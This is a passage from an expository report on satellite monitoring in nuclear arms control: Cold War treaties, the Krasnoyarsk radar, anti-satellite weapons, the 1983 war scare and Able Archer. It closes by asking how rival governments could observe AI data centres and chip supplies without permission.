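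The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). It banned encryption in nearly all missile tests and required each side to give the other its recordings of test data, along with information needed to interpret them. Because both sides had to share almost all of this data, neither had to reveal what it could intercept.

The New START treaty of 2010 did not limit the characteristics that telemetry helps to measure, so it required much less disclosure. The parties agreed each year on how many launches to share telemetry from, up to five per side. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) provided for the United States and Russia to exchange telemetry from one launch each.

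### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they would be little use for guiding interceptors to protect the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

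Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. The radar's position and direction made this hard to believe, but the commission could not settle the argument. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder.

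The Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished radar in September 1987. Two years later the government agreed to tear it down, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. The most likely explanation is that the military wanted to close a gap in its early-warning coverage and chose Krasnoyarsk because a legal site in the far north would have cost more.

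The radar was far too big to hide, and satellites found it, though only after several years of construction. Getting rid of it took six more years. The Soviet Union could end the SA-5 tracking quickly and without embarrassment, but giving up Krasnoyarsk meant abandoning an expensive building and contradicting its own explanation. It gave up the radar only when Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with the United States and new arms treaties.

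### Opening the garage roof

The ban on concealment did not require either side to make its weapons easier to photograph. This mattered little for silos, which stay in one place. But a truck carrying a missile can spend most of its time in a garage, and keeping it in a garage that has always had a roof is not deliberate concealment. Negotiators therefore began to require cooperative measures, which make weapons easier to count from above. In SALT II, for example, they agreed that some bombers carrying cruise missiles should have visible features to distinguish them from bombers without cruise missiles.

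The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further by requiring the Soviet Union to display some of its missiles on request. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the longer-range SS-25, which was also mobile and had a similar first stage. To check that SS-20s were not hidden at SS-25 bases, the United States could request a display at a base of its choice up to six times a year. Within six hours, Soviet crews had to open the garage roofs and bring the missiles outside on their launchers. They had to leave everything in view until twelve hours after the request.

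The short notice made it difficult to move a banned missile away before a satellite passed. It also meant the Soviet Union exposed its mobile missiles only briefly and at one base at a time. Under START I, each side could request up to seven displays a year, of mobile missiles or the bombers at an air base. A request for road-mobile missiles could cover no more than a tenth of the other side's deployed launchers, so most of the force could stay hidden while the inspecting country checked a sample. The displays provided evidence about compliance without giving an attacker the location of every missile.

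### Owning a weapon and using it

An anti-satellite weapon can damage, blind or destroy a satellite. The United States carried out the first test in 1959, when a missile launched from a bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite. During the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed interceptors on two Pacific islands. In 1968 the Soviet Union began testing an interceptor that went into orbit, approached its target and exploded beside it.

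The Soviet Union carried out some of these tests in October 1970, while negotiators were discussing the ban on interference. The French press then reported interference with an American satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office had no sign of this, according to The Space Review, but the reports raised concern in NATO that the agreement might not specifically ban interference.

The Soviet Union stopped testing anti-satellite weapons after 1971 and resumed in 1976, when Article XII had been in force for more than three years. Some Americans called the programme a violation. The State Department disagreed in its 1979 compliance report, saying that the agreements allowed both countries to develop such weapons and prohibited only their use against the other side's national technical means, which had not happened.

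The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985), a study for Congress, reached the same conclusion and added that the agreements protected only satellites that helped to verify them. Article XII did not protect satellites that guided ships or relayed orders to troops.

The United States used the same freedom. In September 1985 an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed an old scientific satellite. The satellite was American, so this did not interfere with Soviet monitoring. Congress soon restricted further tests against objects in space, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1988.

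President Jimmy Carter had tried to limit anti-satellite weapons themselves. American and Soviet negotiators held three rounds of talks in 1978 and 1979, but relations worsened after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the talks never resumed. A permanent test ban might also have left the United States behind, because American officials considered the Soviet interceptor operational, while the newer American one had not yet flown. The Soviet Union proposed space-weapon treaties at the United Nations in 1981 and 1983, but the Reagan administration declined to negotiate on them, saying that compliance would be hard to verify and that the United States needed a way to attack Soviet satellites that could help target American ships.

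Even a ban on purpose-built anti-satellite weapons would have left other ways to attack. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nuclear missiles, missile-defence interceptors and manoeuvrable spacecraft could all threaten some satellites. It also warned about future weapons based in orbit. If such weapons could destroy each other, each government might think in a crisis that its only defence was to fire first. The ban on interference did not remove this pressure, because a government that intended to keep its promise could still fear that an armed rival would not.

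### Lasers and gas fires

Laser attacks were harder to identify than explosions, because a satellite's operators may know that its sensor has detected a very bright light long before they know who or what caused it. In 1975 American officials investigated whether the Soviet Union had used something like a laser to blind American satellites. They concluded that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines and that American monitoring was unaffected. The press still reported Soviet violations afterward.

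In the 1980s the Reagan administration said that lasers at the Soviet test site of Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, could attack satellites. American scientists and congressmen who visited in 1989 found equipment much weaker than the Pentagon had described. The visit weakened the claim about that facility, but did not settle the legal question of when using a laser on a satellite counts as interference, which the negotiators of 1972 had left undefined. A weak beam can measure a satellite's distance without harming it, and a somewhat stronger one can briefly spoil its pictures.

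The lack of a known attack is good evidence that both countries showed restraint, but only weak evidence that Article XII was the reason. Both had come to depend on their own satellites, and destroying the other side's in peacetime could have looked like the opening of a nuclear war. They also never fought the kind of war in which attacking satellites would have been most tempting. The article probably made restraint easier to maintain. Soviet commanders could no longer describe an attack on an American reconnaissance satellite as a defence against illegal spying, and either government could raise an unexplained satellite failure in Geneva before treating it as an attack.

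### What still binds Washington and Moscow

The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty to build a wider missile defence, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, after the required six months' notice. American and Russian satellites kept their legal protection because later treaties repeated the promise not to interfere with them.

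| Treaty | In force | Bans interference | Bans concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Yes | Yes |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 1988–2019 | Yes | Yes |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Yes | Yes |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Since 1990 | Yes | No |

New START was the last treaty to limit the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes a sharp decline in cooperation between the two countries and in Russia's compliance with its arms control commitments. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

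New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe its limits for a year after it ended, but no binding agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Even if both countries still keep to the old limits, the ban on concealing missiles from satellites has lapsed, along with the treaty's own ban on interference.

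The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, still bans interference. Its Article II repeats the first two paragraphs of the ABM Treaty's Article XII almost word for word. The treaty renews automatically every five years unless one party gives notice, and neither government has announced that it is leaving. A companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions has a similar ban.

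It is debatable how many satellites this clause protects. It covers national technical means that verify the limit on tests, which include seismometers and, arguably, the satellites that photograph test sites. A satellite that photographs Russia's Arctic test site may also photograph missile bases, and disabling its camera would stop it from doing either. The case for protection is weaker for a satellite that intercepts only missile telemetry. The two governments have never had to settle the question, and the clause would be a weak basis for protecting everything that New START covered.

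The United Nations Charter also bars states from using force against each other except in cases such as self-defence, and the Outer Space Treaty says they should consult before doing anything in space that might cause harmful interference. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these general rules gave satellites some protection but found its extent unclear.

Recent threats have mostly fallen short of an open attack on another country's satellite. In January 2020 a Russian satellite moved close to an American reconnaissance satellite, and the head of the US Space Force, General John Raymond, publicly complained. Russia may have been collecting information or practising an attack, since the same manoeuvre would serve either purpose. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own dead satellites with a missile from the ground, which created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough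 to track and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. China had destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 2007, and India did the same in 2019. None of the treaties in the table ever bound either country.

In October 2022 a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a UN committee that commercial satellites supporting military operations, as some were in Ukraine, could become legitimate targets for retaliation. The clauses on national technical means were not written with commercial satellites in mind, although governments now buy many of their images from private companies.

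In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Putin denied. That April Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on countries not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty forbids putting such a weapon into orbit, but not building one and keeping it on the ground.

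## Did monitoring reduce the fear of surprise attack?

By 1972 the superpowers had been photographing each other from orbit for a decade and had promised not to interfere with the practice. Neither ever launched a surprise attack on the other, but satellites were only one of several things that may have prevented a nuclear war. Because no such war happened, it is hard to tell how much satellites contributed. Two political scientists therefore studied whether satellites affected conflict among all countries.

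### Sixty years of country pairs

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) compared pairs of countries between 1950 and 2010, looking at whether either country had reconnaissance satellites and whether the two had a militarised dispute with high casualties. In a militarised dispute, one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes kill few people or none, so the study concerns the small share that turn into serious fighting.

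Such disputes were less likely when either the possible attacker or the possible target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. The reduction was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a pattern, but statistical significance doesn't measure the size of the effect.

Satellite owners differ from other countries in many ways that affect how often they fight. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke write that the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Adjusting for distance, for example, helps avoid crediting satellites for peace between Japan and Portugal, which have little to fight about because they are so far apart.

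One proposed explanation is that satellites, unlike most forms of espionage, keep working after the target learns about them. A government that finds an intruder in its computers fixes the vulnerability, and one that identifies a foreign agent keeps him away from its missile bases. Because satellites keep working, an attacker has to assume that the other side will see its troops assembling. The defender, expecting some warning, has less reason to strike first as a precaution.

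Early and Gartzke accept that satellites also help attackers, but they expect this to affect diplomacy more than war. If a secret agent discovers a gap in an enemy's defences, the agent's government cannot mention it in negotiations, because the enemy would repair it, so the government can only use the secret by attacking. When both sides can see a weakness and the weaker side cannot quickly repair it, they are more likely to agree on who would win, and the weaker side has reason to make concessions instead of fighting.

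This argument depends on the weakness being hard to repair. Satellites revealed in 1961 that the Soviet missile force was weak, but it stayed weak for only a few years. During that time, the discovery prompted a White House study of a first strike, and the Soviet Union responded by building more missiles.

### Are satellite owners simply harder to attack?

Until the mid-1990s, every country that operated its own reconnaissance satellites also had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them. An attacker might have left such a country alone because of its nuclear weapons rather than its satellites.

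A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that satellites have no effect, and that each year 1 in 1,000 pairs that include a nuclear power has a serious dispute, against 4 in 1,000 other pairs. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the pairs with a satellite owner include a nuclear power, but only 5 per cent of the remaining pairs do. The pairs with a satellite owner would then have 1.6 serious disputes per 1,000 pairs each year, and the others 3.85. Satellites would appear to prevent more than half of the serious disputes among pairs that have them, but the difference would come entirely from the larger share of those pairs that include a nuclear power.

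Researchers can adjust for nuclear weapons only if some countries have either nuclear weapons or spy satellites but not both. Britain had nuclear weapons and relied on American satellites. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it launched its first spy satellites in 2003, only a few years before the study ends. Statistical methods can't do much with so few cases.

The study could also underestimate any calming effect of satellites if it did not fully adjust for countries' power. Powerful countries have interests all over the world and the means to send troops there, so they tend to get into more disputes than small countries.

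A stricter test would compare each pair of countries only with itself, before and after one of them acquired a satellite. The political scientists Green, Kim and Yoon proposed this method for research on war in general, and when they used it, the well-known link between democracy and peace disappeared. King observed in *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety* that if they were right, the vast majority of statistical studies of military conflict would be invalid. A serious drawback of the method is that most pairs of countries never fight, so there is no change for a satellite to explain.

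Individual cases also show that owning satellites does not keep a country out of serious fighting. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969, seven years after the Soviet Union began flying Zenits. China recovered its first film from orbit in 1975 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. Neither case refutes the study, because its claim is about averages. The study is fair evidence that satellites are correlated with restraint, and weaker evidence that they cause it.

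### A build-up that everyone could see

Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which came after the period the study covers, is a more direct test of the proposed mechanism. From late 2021 Russia assembled well over 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border. Commercial satellites photographed the camps and vehicles, newspapers printed the pictures, and the American government warned its allies that an invasion might follow.

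In January 2022, Gartzke and Early argued on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about the news, that Russia had lost the advantage of surprise. Without it, Russia would need a much larger and more expensive invasion, and they thought this might make President Vladimir Putin hesitate. They also warned that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. That month an American rocket put a Ukrainian reconnaissance satellite into orbit, which nominally made Russia and Ukraine the kind of pair in which the study had found serious disputes least likely.

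Putin invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Gartzke and Early later wrote for 360info that he had used the military build-up to press demands on NATO, so openly that many observers thought he was bluffing. Gartzke and Early compared satellites to security cameras, which discourage crime in general but still record many crimes.

Monitoring can reasonably be compared to security cameras, since a deterrent can work often without working every time. But cameras deter burglars who expect to be caught, and monitoring likewise deters only attackers who think they need surprise. Putin seems to have expected Kyiv to fall within days even though Ukraine had been warned. Monitoring does not change the decision of an attacker who expects to win without surprise, even if those watching him expect him to fail.

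Western governments also disagreed about whether the forces in the satellite images would invade Ukraine. American and British officials predicted an invasion. French intelligence saw the same forces but thought an invasion was unlikely because it would harm Russia too much. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them, which made the second build-up easier to dismiss as a bluff.

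Detection still gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions and send weapons, and gave Ukrainian forces time to move aircraft and air defences before the first missiles arrived. This probably helped Ukraine survive the first weeks, although detection did not prevent the attack.

### What is a clear picture worth?

A large invasion takes weeks to prepare, but a nuclear first strike could begin with missiles already in their silos, leaving the target's government minutes to interpret the evidence. How much any sensor can reassure that government then depends on how often the sensor is wrong and how frightened the government already is.

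The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is preparing an attack at 0.1 per cent. Its sensors would detect 95 per cent of real preparations, but they also raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of the occasions when nothing is happening. Over 100,000 such occasions, the results would be:

| | Rival is preparing an attack | Rival is not | Chance of attack, given the result |
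|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| **No alarm** | 5 | 98,901 | 0.005% |

A picture with no sign of attack lowers the probability of an attack from 0.1 per cent to 0.005 per cent. An alarm raises it to 95/1,094, or 8.7 per cent. Even after an alarm from a good sensor, the odds are still more than ten to one against an attack, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

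In the example at the start of this account, a government did better by striking first once it put the chance of attack above 46 per cent. One alarm leaves a calm government far below that threshold, but the same alarm from the same sensor raises a government's estimate to 83 per cent if it started at 5 per cent. By this arithmetic, any government with a starting estimate above about 0.9 per cent would attack after a single false alarm.

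Monitoring can therefore calm a government most of the time and still be dangerous when relations are bad. With one check a day, this sensor would raise three or four false alarms a year, which would do little harm while relations were good.

A second sensor of a different kind makes it much easier to tell a false alarm from a real attack. If a radar with the same error rates detects nothing, the calm government's estimate of the chance of an attack drops from 8.7 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If the radar also raises the alarm, the estimate rises to 90 per cent. Both figures hold only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated.

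### Watching car parks

In the early 1980s the Soviet leadership was worried. President Ronald Reagan had begun a large military build-up and in March 1983 called the Soviet Union an evil empire. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence branch, told Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's security ministry, that the Soviets had been certain the airliner was a spy plane.

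The KGB had for some time been trying to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, in a project called RYaN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In a March 1981 report, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, described timely detection of an attack as the agency's main task. He became Soviet leader in November 1982. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a list of signs to look for.

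Soviet satellites could photograph American silos, but they could not show whether Reagan had decided to use the missiles inside. Soviet intelligence looked for indirect evidence of such a decision through its RYaN programme. According to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), the signs it watched for included unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock.

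Almost every sign on the list could have an innocent cause, and one cause could produce several signs at once. A large military exercise might fill the car parks, move troops and send officials hurrying out of dinners on the same day. Under the error rates above, three independent alarms would raise an initial estimate of 0.1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If all three had the same innocent explanation, they would count as only one alarm, and the correct estimate would still be 8.7 per cent.

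RYaN's influence is disputed. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent group that advised the White House, described a vicious circle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. The board's study, published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), also describes a Soviet computer model that weighed 40,000 military, political and economic factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power would be only 45 per cent of American power.

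Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and other archives to argue that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Kryuchkov told the East Germans that October that the central decisions about it "have yet to be taken". The Warsaw Pact agencies did not agree on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, considered it a waste of time. This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders would not have started a war because of a RYaN warning. It is weaker evidence that they did not fear an attack, because governments do not usually spend years developing a warning system for a danger they consider imaginary.

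### Five missiles

Photographic satellites were too slow to warn of a missile attack, so both countries also built satellites that detected the heat of a launch. The Soviet system was new in 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, it falsely reported that the United States had fired an intercontinental missile, and then four more.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, had minutes to decide what to report. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he had expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, picked up nothing. Investigators eventually concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

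Petrov in effect made the calculation from the example. An alarm showing five missiles was poor evidence of an attack because an attacker trying to disarm the Soviet Union would almost never start with so few. A different officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. That alone would probably not have led to a launch, since the leadership could still have waited for radar confirmation. But the warning would have reached Andropov's government less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down the airliner, when the government had very little trust in American restraint.

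The same kind of satellite would have been valuable on an ordinary night, when the absence of an alert indicated that no missiles were coming, but on this night it nearly caused the fear of attack it was meant to reduce.

### The exercise in November

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise came at the end of a larger series of manoeuvres, for which the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence. In the exercise's scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led to NATO nuclear strikes, at first limited and then all-out.

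The 1983 version of the exercise had some new features. NATO changed the format of its nuclear messages, and its headquarters pretended to move from normal readiness through the stages of alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet planners knew that an exercise could hide a real attack, because they had used Warsaw Pact manoeuvres to prepare the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

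The Soviet response was unusual. According to Jones and colleagues' summary of the advisory board's study, Soviet forces made more than 36 intelligence flights and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They also suspended all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, apparently to keep aircraft ready for combat.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet forces were going on alert and advised against raising the American alert in return. The exercise ended on 11 November without incident. Perroots had no special knowledge of Soviet fears, and the advisory board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The US Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the halt in Soviet flights until a week after it began.

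### How close was the danger?

In May 1984, an American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence six years later, with more than 75 interviews, and disagreed. It thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack, and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger".

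Perroots had prompted that review with a memorandum in January 1989. He reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had issued an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and he asked what might have happened if American forces had gone on alert in response. Two senior CIA officials replied that the episode was worrisome and his concerns were partly justified. In 2025 the State Department, citing a court ruling, removed the memorandum and related documents from its published history of the period. The National Security Archive (2025) then published its own copies.

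Miles objects that nearly all this evidence comes from Western files, which can show only what Americans thought the Soviets believed. The story of a near-war began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, but none of the KGB documents he smuggled out connects RYaN with Able Archer. Senior Soviet officials later said they had never heard of Able Archer, and Russian memoirs that discuss the airliner at length do not mention the exercise. Warsaw Pact defence ministers who met that autumn worried about the West pulling ahead in weapons, not about an imminent attack.

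Miles also quotes Andropov's view in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The remark is striking because Andropov sponsored RYaN, but he made it two tense years before the exercise.

Some accounts date the exercise from 2 November, but *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (Unredacted, 2017) reproduces a letter that rejects that date, citing a US Air Force report written at the time. Miles dates its start to 7 November, three days after Soviet forces stopped their flights. If he is right, nothing NATO did in the exercise itself can have caused them to stop, though the airlift and the preparatory messages may have contributed.

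Much of the disagreement disappears if one side is describing Soviet air units and the other the Soviet political leadership. There is good evidence that air units in Central Europe went on an abnormal alert, because American sensors recorded it at the time. Nobody has produced similar evidence that the political leadership considered striking first, so it was probably not close to deciding on war. But the danger Schelling saw in nervous alarm systems did not depend on such a decision. If NATO had answered the Soviet alert with a real one, the Soviet Union would have had a much better reason to be afraid.

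The episode suggests that monitoring had not removed the fear of surprise attack. The Soviet Union had flown reconnaissance satellites for more than twenty years, the last eleven under treaty protection, but it still could not be sure that a NATO exercise was only an exercise. American sensors were also of little help to Washington, because analysts who knew that NATO was not about to attack found it hard to imagine that anyone else might doubt it. The advisory board questioned how well national technical means would detect defensive moves that Soviet forces made out of fear.

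### Submarines that could be counted but not located

Secure second-strike forces, rather than monitoring, may explain why neither superpower attacked, since they discourage a surprise attack whether or not anyone is watching. Missile submarines made retaliation fairly dependable from the 1960s, first for the United States and later for the Soviet Union.

A satellite photograph of a missile base shows both how many launchers there are and where they are. Satellites could also help count submarine launchers, because a submarine spent years in a shipyard, where its hull and missile-tube hatches could be photographed, and later returned to a known port for repairs and supplies. The 1972 Interim Agreement relied on such photographs in limiting the Soviet Union to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers and the United States to 44 with 710. But satellite cameras could not track a submarine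 after it dived in the open ocean.

Each side could therefore know roughly how many missiles the other had at sea without being able to destroy them. In the earlier example's terms, counting submarines made exaggerated fears less likely but did not lower F, the loss from attacking a rival that would have waited. The photographs of 1961 had also lowered F.

Soviet missile submarines were not fully protected from surprise attack. They were noisier than American submarines, and American microphones on the seabed could often track them. The Soviet navy also kept most of them in port, where an attack could have destroyed them. From the 1970s, new missiles could reach the United States from Soviet home waters, so the submarines could stay where other ships could guard them and no longer had to pass the microphones.

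The timing of the war scare somewhat supports the view that secure forces mattered more than monitoring. Soviet satellites were at least as good in 1983 as in the calmer early 1970s, but the politics had changed, and so had the expected safety of Soviet weapons. According to Miles, Warsaw Pact leaders feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most Soviet forces on the ground, and that Reagan's planned missile defence would stop the rest. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. These gave Soviet commanders another reason to strike first if they thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons, according to a CIA report published by the National Security Archive.

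Soviet leaders could anticipate most of these weapons, because American newspapers covered them in detail and satellites could photograph the bases. Better knowledge of the programmes did not make them less threatening. But the effect of that knowledge is hard to isolate, because hostility between the two governments rose at the same time and may have made the same weapons look more dangerous.

Secure nuclear forces cannot easily explain Early and Gartzke's result, however. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models two nuclear powers and finds that the temptation to strike first makes conventional war between them much less likely, presumably because neither wants to start a fight that could turn nuclear. If each side's forces can survive a first strike, that danger is smaller and a limited war is less frightening. On this argument, secure forces help prevent nuclear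 attack but make conventional war more likely, so something else, possibly satellites, must explain the smaller number of deadly disputes. Both explanations may be right, secure forces for nuclear war and satellites for conventional war.

Monitoring can also weaken the military forces that make it safe to be monitored. The Space Policy Institute at George Washington University describes research in declassified files on how reconnaissance technology helped make American nuclear and conventional targeting more flexible late in the Cold War. Breaking Defense's *Fearing US hostility, Russia could escalate early in a space conflict* (2025) reports that a RAND study found some Russian analysts today suspect Washington of planning to use space in a disarming attack on Russia's nuclear forces. RAND advised American officials to prepare for a space crisis in which Russia might not communicate usefully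 with them.

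## What could AI rivals see of each other without permission?

American analysts could count Soviet missiles from orbit because a silo was large, stayed in one place and took many months to build. The nearest equivalent for AI is the data centre, a building or campus full of specialised chips. The largest are easy to find, and analysts already photograph them from commercial satellites without asking the owners. Unlike a silo, though, a data centre has many uses. The same chips may train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, with no change that a camera could see.

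In an early and fairly hopeful comparison, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argued that, with enough preparation, checking rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks governments had already managed with nuclear weapons. The strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, but an earlier system, designed around nuclear sites that governments had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Nuclear inspectors also had an advantage because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, whereas AI chips give off nothing until they are powered on.

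Baker placed most hope in inspections and in devices built into the chips, both of which need the other side's consent. Without that consent, a rival has to rely on what it can observe of buildings, electricity use, heat and shipments.

### Counting fans

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of 96 large AI data centres. Its analysts find candidates in news reports, permits and satellite pictures, then buy sharper images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

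The analysts learn the most from the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They identify the type of unit, count and measure the fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. That tells them roughly how much power the chips can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the building works out at about 212 megawatts.

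The method is not always so accurate, and product specifications suggest that it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its predictions with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. It expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value should usually be between 70 and 140. The analysts adjusted their model to fit some of the figures they compared it with, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar sites.

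Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Even with a perfect estimate of a site's power, an observer would need to know which chips it uses to work out how much computing it can do. Analysts measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. They usually can't see which chips are inside, so they infer them from the owner's purchases. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 480. An observer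 who guessed the wrong chips could therefore misjudge a site's capacity by more than a factor of two.

Satellites can still expose a boast, as they did Khrushchev's. In January 2026 the owner of Colossus 2 claimed it was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images suggested it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's more recent figure for the site is 946 megawatts.

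### A Chinese site from above

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one site from October 2023, when contractors began clearing the land. In June 2025 an image showed coloured streaks on some cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, and the analysts concluded that the first building was running. In March 2026 they saw vapour above that building. Another building had no vapour and still had a crane over it, so they did not count it as fully operational until May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Parked cars alone would have been weak evidence, as they were for the KGB in 1983, but turning fans are much harder to explain if a building is not running.

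By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated total capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

The first building took about 20 months from land clearing to operation, roughly as long as a Soviet missile complex. A long run of clear pictures showing no construction should therefore be good evidence that no very large data centre is being built, as it was for new missile complexes by 1968.

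Forecasts are less reliable. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The images show only one more building under construction, and the rest of the forecast relies on local announcements, a guess at the chip model and an assumption about how full the racks will be.

Observers also have to know where to look. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. An intelligence agency would probably find more, since Epoch AI relies largely on public sources and most of the sites it lists are in the United States.

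### Electricity and heat

AI data centres draw power day and night, so their demand is much steadier than an office building's. The electricity company holds the records that show this, and a foreign rival would have to steal them or get the company's help. An observer can see a substation and power lines from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that infrared satellites might recognise a working data centre because its temperature hardly changes during the day.

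These signs point to a large, steady user of electricity, but it may not be an AI data centre. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw as much power as a large AI site. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centres from other data centres. None of these signs shows what the chips are calculating.

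### Following the chips

Chip production is easier to watch because few companies do it. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. An observer can start with a handful of factories and follow the sales from there.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

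Smuggling shows how hard it is to close that gap. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is wide mostly because the analysts don't know what share of smuggling investigators detect, which they put anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent.

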